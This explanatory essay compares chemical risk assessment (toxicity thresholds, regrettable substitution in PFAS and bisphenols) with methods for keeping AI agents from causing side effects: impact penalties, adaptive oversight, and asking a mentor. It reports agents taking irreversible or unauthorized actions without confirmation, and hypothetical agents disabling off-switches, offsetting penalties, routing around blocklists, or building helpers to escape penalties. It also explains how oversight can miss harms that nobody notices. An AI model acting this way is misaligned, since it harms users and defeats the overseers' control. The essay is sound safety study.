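The thresholds for the three classes come from animal studies of 613 chemicals. Researchers took the lowest no-effect level for each chemical and found the value that 95 percent of the chemicals in its class exceeded. For Class III this was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day. Dividing by 100 for uncertainty and multiplying by a body weight of 60 kilograms gives a threshold of 90 micrograms a day. Class II contained only 28 chemicals, so its threshold depends heavily on the one or two most toxic.

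A general threshold is dangerous for unusually potent substances, and it means little for types of substance that were not in the data. More and colleagues therefore exclude several groups:

- **Unusually potent or persistent in the body:** steroids, some families of very potent carcinogens, and substances that may accumulate in the body, such as dioxins.
- **Not covered by the data:** metals and other inorganic substances, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances and organosilicon compounds.

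Assessors also may not use the threshold to avoid tests that European food law requires.

GenX shows how much the exclusions matter. Its fluorine puts it in Class III, where the threshold of 1.5 micrograms per kilogram a day is 500 times the EPA's safe dose for GenX. Much of the gap comes from the EPA's extra uncertainty factors, but the harmless dose in mice was also unusually low for the class. An assessor might exclude GenX because other PFAS accumulate in the body, but GenX seems to accumulate less in people than PFOA does, so without specific data the assessor could decide either way.

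Assigning a substance to a class can also introduce error, because it involves up to 33 questions, mostly about structure, and some are open to interpretation. In *Evaluating the consistency of judgments*, Firman, Boobis and colleagues (2024) compared classifications of more than 3,000 substances. Expert panels agreed with each other at least 97 percent of the time, but with software only about 70 percent of the time. The agreement between panels is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because one panel had taken most of its classifications from another. Confusing Class I with Class III changes the permitted dose by a factor of 20.

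More recent work has largely supported the approach. *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics* reports that an international workshop in 2025 reaffirmed the thresholds and discussed replacing fixed cutoffs with ranges of probability. *Characterization of medical device constituents* derives new thresholds for chemicals in medical devices, with different values for different lengths of exposure. Checking directly how often people fall ill at doses below a threshold is much harder, because such cases would be rare and difficult to trace to one chemical.

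### Regrettable substitution

When a manufacturer can no longer use a chemical, the best replacement is often a very similar molecule. The similarity that makes it a good replacement can also make it harmful, a problem critics call "regrettable substitution."

Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and food-can linings, mimics the hormone estrogen. Around 2010, governments began to ban it from baby bottles, and shoppers looked for products labeled "BPA-free". Some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, especially in receipt paper. The two molecules have the same pair of rings, with a different link between them. Few people had studied bisphenol S before its use spread, but later laboratory studies found that it also mimics estrogen. In 2023 the European Union added it to its list of substances of very high concern. Read-across from BPA would have predicted the problem, but companies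 had little reason to look for it.

The switch from PFOA to GenX was less careless. The EPA started a program in 2006 to eliminate PFOA emissions by 2015, and by June 2008 it had reviewed more than 100 alternatives. EPA's *New Chemical Review of Alternatives for PFOA and Related Chemicals* explains that the agency checked them for the problems already known from older chemicals of this type. DuPont's notices for GenX included 28-day studies in mice and rats. The EPA's 2009 consent order required longer studies and, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Investigation At US EPA Probes Oversight Of GenX Manufacture*, the capture of 99 percent of releases. But the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, points out that the order did not cover GenX formed as a byproduct of making other substances. Chemours has indicated that such byproducts had been entering the Cape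 Fear River for decades.

EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for GenX Chemicals* (2023) finds that GenX, the shorter molecule, seems to accumulate less in people than PFOA, but lasts about as long in the environment and travels farther in water. A two-year study also found tumors in rats exposed to GenX.

It is harder to say which chemical is more toxic. According to Food Packaging Forum's *US EPA publishes final toxicity assessment for GenX chemicals* (2021), the EPA's safe dose in 2021 was 3 nanograms per kilogram a day for GenX and 20 for PFOA, which made the replacement look more toxic. In 2024, after new evidence from human studies, the EPA lowered PFOA's safe dose to 0.03, a hundredth of the figure for GenX. A replacement can look better or worse than the original simply because scientists have studied one of them more.

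### Restricting a whole class

Regulators can prevent this kind of substitution by restricting a whole class of similar chemicals. *Request to Reconsider Denial of Petition to Require Health* (2021) lists 54 PFAS from the Chemours plant in North Carolina that researchers have found in the local environment or in people. Testing them one at a time would take many years, and the company could replace each restricted chemical with another in the meantime. Separate tests also miss the effects of the mixture that people near the plant drink.

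The main objection is that a class may contain harmless members. For example, many definitions of PFAS include the solid coating on a nonstick pan, whose molecules are too large to enter cells easily. However, factories may release more dangerous PFAS while making the coating. A broad ban can also remove products that are hard to replace, such as some medical devices.

Chemicals can also be classed by what they do instead of by their structure. TSCA has a special rule for substances that persist, accumulate in living things and are toxic. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in a case on decaBDE that the EPA can't leave such a substance unregulated just because exposure is low, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Changing a few atoms is less likely to take a chemical out of this kind of class, but someone has to measure those properties first.

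The best compromise is probably to restrict the class and exempt members that pass a test. If each member brings a benefit of 100, and one in five causes a loss of 1,000, allowing them all loses 100 per member on average. Banning them all avoids that loss but gives up the benefit of the harmless ones. By the formula for the value of a check, a perfect test is worth up to 80 per member, so exemptions make sense if it costs less. If it costs more, the harmless members stay banned too.

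### The nearest precedent of an action

An agent can use something like read-across by looking for the most similar past action with a known outcome. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Some learning theory assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, but that assumption is useful only if the measure of similarity reflects what can go wrong.

Estimating harm from tested cases is harder for actions than for chemicals, because a molecule keeps its structure wherever it goes. The same delete command may be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether a setting elsewhere directs it to a test copy or to live data. A comparison therefore has to cover the target and the context as well as the command. Suppose the agent is about to delete an unrecorded storage volume on a company's main server, and it finds four possible precedents.

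| Earlier action | Important difference | Value as a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a volume on a test copy | Nobody depended on the data | Shows only that the command works |
| Detached another volume on the same server | Someone could reattach it | Says little about permanent loss |
| Deleted a volume there after its owner agreed | Nobody has agreed this time | Weak |
| Deleted another volume from the same finished project, with no complaints for a year | The contents may differ | Fairly strong |

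As with chemicals, it helps to know why the earlier action did no harm. A deletion that was harmless because the company had a working backup is a good precedent for other deletions with working backups. If nobody knows why the deletion was harmless, the company may just have been lucky.

The European officials' asymmetry would also suit an action gate. The gate could stop an action because a close precedent caused harm, but it would not permit an irreversible action just because a close precedent was harmless. That would cause some unnecessary delays, but those are easier to correct than a lost payroll history.

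A company could also let agents make very small changes without any precedent, much as the threshold of toxicological concern allows very small doses of untested chemicals. It would still need a list of exclusions, because some small changes can do serious harm. Losing an encryption key, a tiny file, can make every backup unreadable. The list should include passwords, access rights, backup settings and messages to customers, however small the change.

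Regrettable substitution also has a counterpart in agents, which may get around a blocklist by trying another route. To prevent this, the gate has to account for what each tool does.

### Teaching small agents what their tools do

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built EffectWorld, a simulated world in which every tool comes with a description of its effects. Each tool is labeled by whether it only computes, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes an irreversible change, such as sending an email. The description also lists what the tool reads and changes, and whether using it twice has the same result as using it once. Software can then replay an agent's actions and check, for example, whether it asked the user before every irreversible step. By default the agent doesn't see the labels, but its instructions tell it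 to ask.

The researchers trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters on office tasks, such as moving meetings and answering email. Its success rate rose from 53 to 99 percent on the kinds of task it had practiced, and from 74 to 83 percent in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. On the office tasks, the original model took irreversible steps without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks, and training almost eliminated these steps.

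In the shop, the training had the opposite effect. The original model bought, canceled or refunded something without asking 7 times in 547 tasks. After the main training it did so 24 times, and after training on other versions of the data, between 19 and 64 times. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general, so in effect it grouped actions by the name of the tool.

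To counter this, the researchers added the labels to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples. That version produced the 19 cases, only slightly fewer than 24. The 64 cases came from training the model to decline requests that none of its tools could fulfill. The model got better at declining them, but it also became more likely to buy and refund things without asking. Training the model on pairs of good and bad actions cut the number to 5, but success in the shop fell to 67 percent.

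Three other small models also took more unconfirmed steps in the shop after training. This evidence is weaker because before training they completed fewer than 15 percent of the shopping tasks and had fewer chances to do harm. The study covers no model above 4 billion parameters, so the much larger models that many companies use may generalize better. Its simulated user approves every proposal that it recognizes, even one to change the wrong thing.

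The labels are still a promising basis for an action gate, because they let software check a rule such as "ask before anything irreversible" across very different tools. However, each label applies to every use of a tool, so deleting a meeting counts as irreversible even if the calendar is a test copy. The list of what the tool changes identifies the meeting, but a gate would also need information on whether the calendar is live and backed up.

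## Penalizing large effects when harm cannot be specified

The labels in EffectWorld help only because somebody wrote down what each tool changes, and nobody can label a harm that nobody has thought of. Impact regularization is meant to work without such labels. Designers subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for any large change, whatever the change is.

Designers usually reward an agent for finishing its task and give everything else a value of zero. In *Impact Regularization*, Turner and Multicore describe an AI that is rewarded for crossing a room and makes a huge mess while sprinting across it. The designers could add penalties for broken vases and spilled paint, but they could never list every harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that people have already arranged much of the world to suit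 themselves. Penalizing large changes is therefore a rough way to protect things that nobody has listed.

Most of these penalties have the same form:

reward = task reward − λ × (distance from the baseline)

The penalty measures the agent's impact against a baseline, and λ sets how much that impact counts against reward. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, because some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. A ban on irreversible acts would forbid breaking the eggs, but a moderate penalty can allow that and still make the agent walk around a vase.

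### Relative reachability

One simple measure of distance from the baseline is whether the agent can still return to it. But after the first irreversible act it no longer can, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the average of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state *x* to state *y* by the best route, and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away scores 0.97, and one the agent can never reach scores 0. If the world is now in state *x*, the baseline is *b* and there are *n* possible states, the distance is

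*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*x*; *y*), 0)

where the sum runs over every state *y*. Only losses count, because the maximum turns any gain into zero.

Suppose a disk holds three files without backups. Each file is either present or gone, which makes eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, deleting one file puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Deleting all three leaves only one state reachable, for a penalty of 7/8.

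This measure treats a payroll file and a scratch file alike. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, but then somebody has to know which states matter. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, and the number of states doubles with each file, so 30 files produce more than a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid.

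### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but should remain about equally able to achieve. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could earn on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best on that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

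penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

scale = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want, because the method relies on overlap between goals. Wrecking a factory's machines interferes with almost anything someone might want to do there, so even randomly chosen auxiliary goals may protect what the designers want.

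AUP penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would let it achieve more on nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

### The penalty on a deletion

The agent in the earlier example needs to free disk space and finds an unrecorded volume. Its designers have given it three auxiliary goals; the values here are invented.

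| | Do nothing | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct last year's accounts | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Run the company website | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Produce the monthly report | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The scale is 8 + 6 + 5 = 19. Deleting is therefore worth 10 − 10λ/19, and archiving is worth 7 − λ/19. Without a penalty, the agent deletes the volume. Archiving becomes better than deleting once λ exceeds 57/9, or about 6.3, and remains better than doing nothing until λ reaches 133. The agent can make this choice without knowing what is on the volume, as long as it can estimate how deletion would affect the three goals.

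Now suppose the agent finds another volume that holds only the keys that unlock the company's backups. None of the three goals uses the backups, so deleting this volume leaves their values at 8, 6 and 5. The penalty is zero, and deletion is worth 10 whatever λ is. If archiving still lowers the first goal's value to 7, perhaps because the copy takes up space that the accounts need, a higher λ increases deletion's advantage over archiving.

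A fourth goal, restoring the backups, would fix this. If that goal is worth 9 after doing nothing or archiving and 0 after deletion, the scale becomes 28 and archiving scores highest once λ exceeds 10.5. But the designers would have to think of that goal, or a randomly chosen goal would have to depend on the keys by chance.

Some harms may never affect the agent's goals. AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. An agent that publishes a patient's medical records may still be able to do everything it could do before, while the patient bears the whole loss.

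### Choosing a baseline

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step. Researchers have tried three main baselines, and each can give the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Fault | What a disk agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The world when the agent started | Interference: it prevents changes that other people make | Restore files that a colleague deleted on purpose |
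| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: it undoes its own work after collecting the reward | Clear the disk, then fill it again |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest step | It misses delayed effects | Schedule a deletion for midnight without any penalty |

Krakovna and colleagues built small test worlds to show the first two faults. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with its initial state may take the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent can collect its reward and then reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

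With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, designers can add rollouts, which simulate what would happen next with and without the latest action. A rollout that runs past midnight would include the scheduled deletion.

Stepwise inaction also removes the incentive for useful repairs. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens a front door to go shopping, letting in wind that could blow over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty.

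Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car stops steering on a winding road, it crashes. Measured against that baseline, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues consider finding a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The first experiments used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues ran five tests, each with one thing the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing its own rescue of a vase, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. AUP with stepwise inaction and nine-step rollouts passed all five. An ordinary agent failed the first three. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests.

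The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than whether a measure was based on states or goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used the stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains. In Krakovna and colleagues' three main test worlds, both measures did well with that baseline.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random. Five were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test, which supports the idea that goals overlap. But the test worlds each had only dozens of states and one side effect designed in advance.

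SafeLife was a harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells but not for preserving the green patterns around it. Testers measure how much it disturbs those patterns.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary goal, which they derived from a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

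| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

So an agent could sometimes cause much less damage without earning less reward, although the benefit varied widely. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn, which would explain the higher rewards.

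The results were sensitive to the settings. In separate runs on the easy task, an agent without a penalty had a side-effect score of 4.25 and a reward of 31.4. With λ at 0.1, the score fell to 2.19 and the reward only to 30.9. Raising λ to 0.5 cut the score to 0.99 but also cut the reward to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals did not reliably help. With four, the agent caused more side effects than with one and earned less than a third as much reward. An agent can also do damage while it is still learning what the penalty discourages.

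### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

According to Kovalenko and Redchych, researchers have mostly tested current language-model agents for side effects rather than trained them to avoid side effects. These agents don't come with a table of values for auxiliary goals, but AUP's formula also works with other kinds of scores. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, which replaces the auxiliary goals with several overseers. These overseers can be smaller AI models.

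At each step the main agent has a list of possible actions and gives each one a utility score, *U*. The list always includes a cautious baseline action, *a*₀. Each overseer *i* also gives every action a score, *q*ᵢ, and the penalty is the total difference from the scores for the baseline:

Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest *U* − λΔ. It then observes the loss ℓ, which is between 0 and 1, and adjusts λ:

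λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η scales each adjustment to λ. If both are 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one step with a loss of 1, which matches the accepted average of 0.1.

This leads to a guarantee. Let *M* be a value of λ high enough that the system always chooses the baseline action. After *T* steps, the average loss is at most

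α + ((*M* − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

where λ₀ is the starting value. The proof uses the fact that λ records the running total of losses above the target. Once λ passes *M*, the system takes only the baseline action, which causes no loss, so λ can't rise any further. The total excess therefore has a limit, and its effect on the average shrinks over time. If *M* is 1, λ starts at 0, and α and η are both 0.1, the limit is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

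Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, while five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The researchers ran each setting ten times, with 100 steps per run.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
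|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed fairly close to their targets, and the slight overshoot at the 5 percent target is unsurprising after only 100 steps. The 15 percent target did not reduce reward in the first game, but even that target reduced it by about a fifth in the second.

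Adjusting λ also helped in a gridworld where the danger varied with the seasons. At nearly the same violation rate, the adaptive method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed λ. In winter, when there was little to harm, the fixed λ made the agent wait up to 33 steps in a row.

These results depend on somebody being able to recognize the harms. In the text games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted violations in 13 known categories, and the system used those counts both to measure losses and to choose the baseline action. An uncharacterized harm would not fit any of these categories. If nobody notices a harm, the system records a loss of zero and lowers λ, as it would after a safe step. With the numbers above, 100 unnoticed harms in a row would lower λ by 1, enough to take it from full caution to no penalty.

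Late reports are less of a problem if the delay has a limit. A maximum delay of *D* steps adds *D*/*T* to the guarantee after *T* steps, so a maximum delay of 30 steps adds 0.03 after 1,000 steps. For a harm that takes as long to appear as mesothelioma, the delay could be longer than the time the system is in use.

The guarantee also requires a baseline action that causes no loss, and overseers that score every other action differently from the baseline. If they score a harmful action the same as the baseline, Δ is zero and no value of λ can stop it, as with the encryption keys.

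Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls the average loss. One disaster in 10,000 otherwise harmless steps gives an average loss of at most 0.0001, far below a 5 percent target, even if the disaster destroys the company. For such cases, they recommend monitoring individual actions.

### Objections and replies

An agent might escape the penalty by building a helper. AUP measures what the original agent could achieve, so a helper may be free to cause large changes that leave that unchanged. Turner and Multicore point to this problem with current impact measures. For example, a helper could delete the company's volumes but keep a private copy of the data that the original agent needs for its three auxiliary goals. Everybody else would lose the data, but the values for those goals would stay at 8, 6 and 5.

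One reply is that creating a capable helper is itself a large change. If the agent could use the helper to rebuild the accounts faster, the first goal's value would rise and AUP would penalize the gain. But this reply fails if the helper is designed to refuse requests to rebuild the accounts.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a more thorough reply. It gives the agent five separate aims, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact aim uses a version of AUP for agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The weights on the aims are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for more than a minimal impact. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation, which allows for small errors in learning the aims and also covers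 agents that create other agents.

Ranking low impact strictly above the task makes it harder for a high task reward to override caution, but it can't add a missing auxiliary goal. It may also make the agent too cautious. Archiving the unrecorded volume has a small but nonzero impact, so the agent might let the disk fill up instead.

Delayed effects remain difficult even with rollouts. Suppose an agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With γ at 0.996, comparing single steps gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, although the full effect is 250. Rollouts recover most of that difference if they run long enough and the agent's model is accurate. But a nine-day rollout won't include a payroll job that runs once a year, and no rollout can include an effect that the model leaves out.

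Designers also have to decide what the agent does during a rollout. In AUP's rollouts, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't then plan its landing, so the simulation may predict a fall that would never happen. They suggest letting the simulated agent follow its actual plan.

Choosing λ is hard because the useful range may be narrow. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the disk example the useful range is wide, from 6.3 to 133, but the designers would know that only if they knew all the values in the table.

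Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a value for λ from a simple model. The agent starts with an imperfect goal, and at each step people tell it the true one with a fixed probability *p*. Until then, the best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whatever the true goal turns out to be. For a penalty similar to AUP's, λ should equal *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.11 if *p* is 0.1 and 9 if *p* is 0.9.

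An agent should therefore be more careful when it expects a correction soon, because it will soon need the options it has kept open. This resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for delaying irreversible development. But the formula requires a probability for each possible true goal and assumes that people will eventually state the true goal in full. Someone who doesn't know a harm exists can't include it in a correction. Calibrated Collective Oversight avoids these assumptions by learning λ from losses, but it can learn only from losses that someone observes.

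### A limit on exposure

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a chemical plant run by an AI that earns a reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some of the reactions it can choose produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others produce toxic waste. Since the penalty depends only on mass, the AI would prefer a reaction that releases 100 kilograms of poison to an equally productive one that releases 10 tonnes of oxygen. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, would only strengthen that preference, until the plant shut down. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

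The penalty in this example works like a cap on exposure, such as the low-volume exemption under TSCA, which limits the damage from many substances without identifying the toxic ones. AUP's measure is better than mass because it reflects what the agent can still do, but it covers only harms that affect the auxiliary goals. It is most useful when damage grows with the amount of change, as when an agent is about to delete 400 volumes instead of one.

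A penalty on large effects can miss small harmful acts, and current agents commit many small unauthorized ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models made at least one change the user had not authorized in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. The rate was 12.8 percent among runs that met the user's goal, or 4.1 percent when tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions were excluded. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

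In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. Some agents picked one and sent it without asking. The study measured whether the user had authorized each change, not how much harm it did, and many of these mistakes may have been trivial. But if the wrong email contained confidential figures, sending it could do serious harm while barely changing what the agent could do next, so an impact penalty probably wouldn't prevent this. The study's software caught such changes by comparing them with a list of what the user had allowed.

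The threshold of toxicological concern has a similar weakness, and a list of exclusions would again cover only dangers that the designers already know.

AUP also ignores how familiar an action is. An agent's first use of a command gets the same penalty as a command it has run a thousand times if both have the same estimated effect on the auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designers for feedback instead of only lowering its reward. That would help with large changes, but not with an unfamiliar action whose estimated impact is small. In that case, the agent would need some other reason to defer to a mentor, such as the unfamiliarity itself.

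## Asking for help or holding back in unfamiliar situations

Learning theorists have studied agents that treat unfamiliarity itself as a reason for caution. They start with a choice between two actions that the agent has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, and once it has tried one, it is too late to use what it has learned. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which no agent can reliably solve by trial alone.

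Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent. They try everything and make up for early mistakes later, which works in a video game that restarts after each loss. Some measures of success also hide permanent mistakes. Regret is the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what a reference policy would earn. Some definitions compare the two only from the agent's current state, so an agent trapped in Hell has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start both from the same state and let them run separately. If the reference policy reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret grows with every step.

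### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give an agent a mentor, which is a trusted person or policy. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor names. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

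An agent that asked at every step would be safe, but the mentor would make all the decisions. To ask less often, the agent has to reuse the mentor's earlier answers. The model therefore relies on an assumption called "local generalization", which states that applying an answer to a new situation at distance *d* from the old one adds at most *L* × *d* to the probability of catastrophe, where *L* is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot.

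Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof constructs a world in which old answers are of little use. Suppose the possible situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. With *L* = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times. But over a million steps the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

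The second result is positive. If the mentor's choices follow a pattern that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a world without catastrophes, an agent can learn it in a world with them. As the number of steps grows, both the total risk of catastrophe the agent adds, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall toward zero.

The agent does this by limiting how many mistakes it makes and how much each can raise the probability of catastrophe. It keeps a set of candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and gives less weight to policies that disagreed with the answer. This standard method, called Hedge, keeps mistakes rare. Before following its chosen policy, the agent also looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor. With *L* = 1 and a distance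 limit of 0.001, even 100 mistakes would add at most 0.1 to the probability of catastrophe.

The agent with the full disk might have learned to delete scratch volumes that nobody has opened for two years. It could then delete another such volume without asking, but it would ask about an encrypted volume unlike any the mentor had ruled on.

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so the 2025 paper extends the result to reward. The agent's regret comes partly from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and partly from acting worse than the mentor in the situations it reaches. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, in the sense of the first paper, keeps both parts small. Its average regret per step therefore falls toward zero, even when some actions have permanent effects.

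### The price of self-sufficiency

In the 2025 paper, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions in which situations differ. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions, *n* | Exponent | Bound after a million steps | Steps until the bound is 1% of *T* |
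|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10^44 |

With ten dimensions, the guarantee allows the agent to ask on more than half of its first million steps, because nearby precedents become scarce as dimensions are added. Dividing a line into tenths gives 10 segments to cover with past answers, but dividing each of ten dimensions into tenths gives 10 billion cells. Storage volumes can easily differ in ten respects, including size, age, file types, encryption and the programs that use them.

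These are worst-case bounds for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could improve them significantly. Current language models start with a lot of knowledge, so they might need help far less often. The algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because building its set of candidate policies takes too much computation.

### Assuming the worst

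Other cautious agents keep many theories of how the world works and plan for the ones that predict bad outcomes, instead of measuring distance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects its most probable theories until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them.

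Suppose the agent thinks that an unrecorded volume holds scratch files with probability 0.90, payroll records with probability 0.07 and backup keys with probability 0.03. If its theories must cover at least 95 percent of the total probability, the agent considers the first two and plans as though the volume might hold payroll records. It ignores the backup keys unless the required share is raised to, say, 98 percent. The agent hands control to a mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better than its own pessimistic plan.

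Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event in a class that the designers choose in advance, though its mentor might. The designers do not have to describe the particular event, which makes the result attractive for harms that nobody has characterized.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply pessimism to individual actions. They compare their method to a committee in which each member has a theory that fits the data and one unknown member is right. A majority vote can miss a harm if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the right member's estimate. The agent blocks an action if that highest estimate exceeds a limit.

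A theory joins the committee only if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the probability that the agent initially gave the true theory, the committee includes the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. So if the true theory started at 1 percent and the designers want 95 percent confidence, α has to be below 0.0005. A threshold that low may admit some very far-fetched theories.

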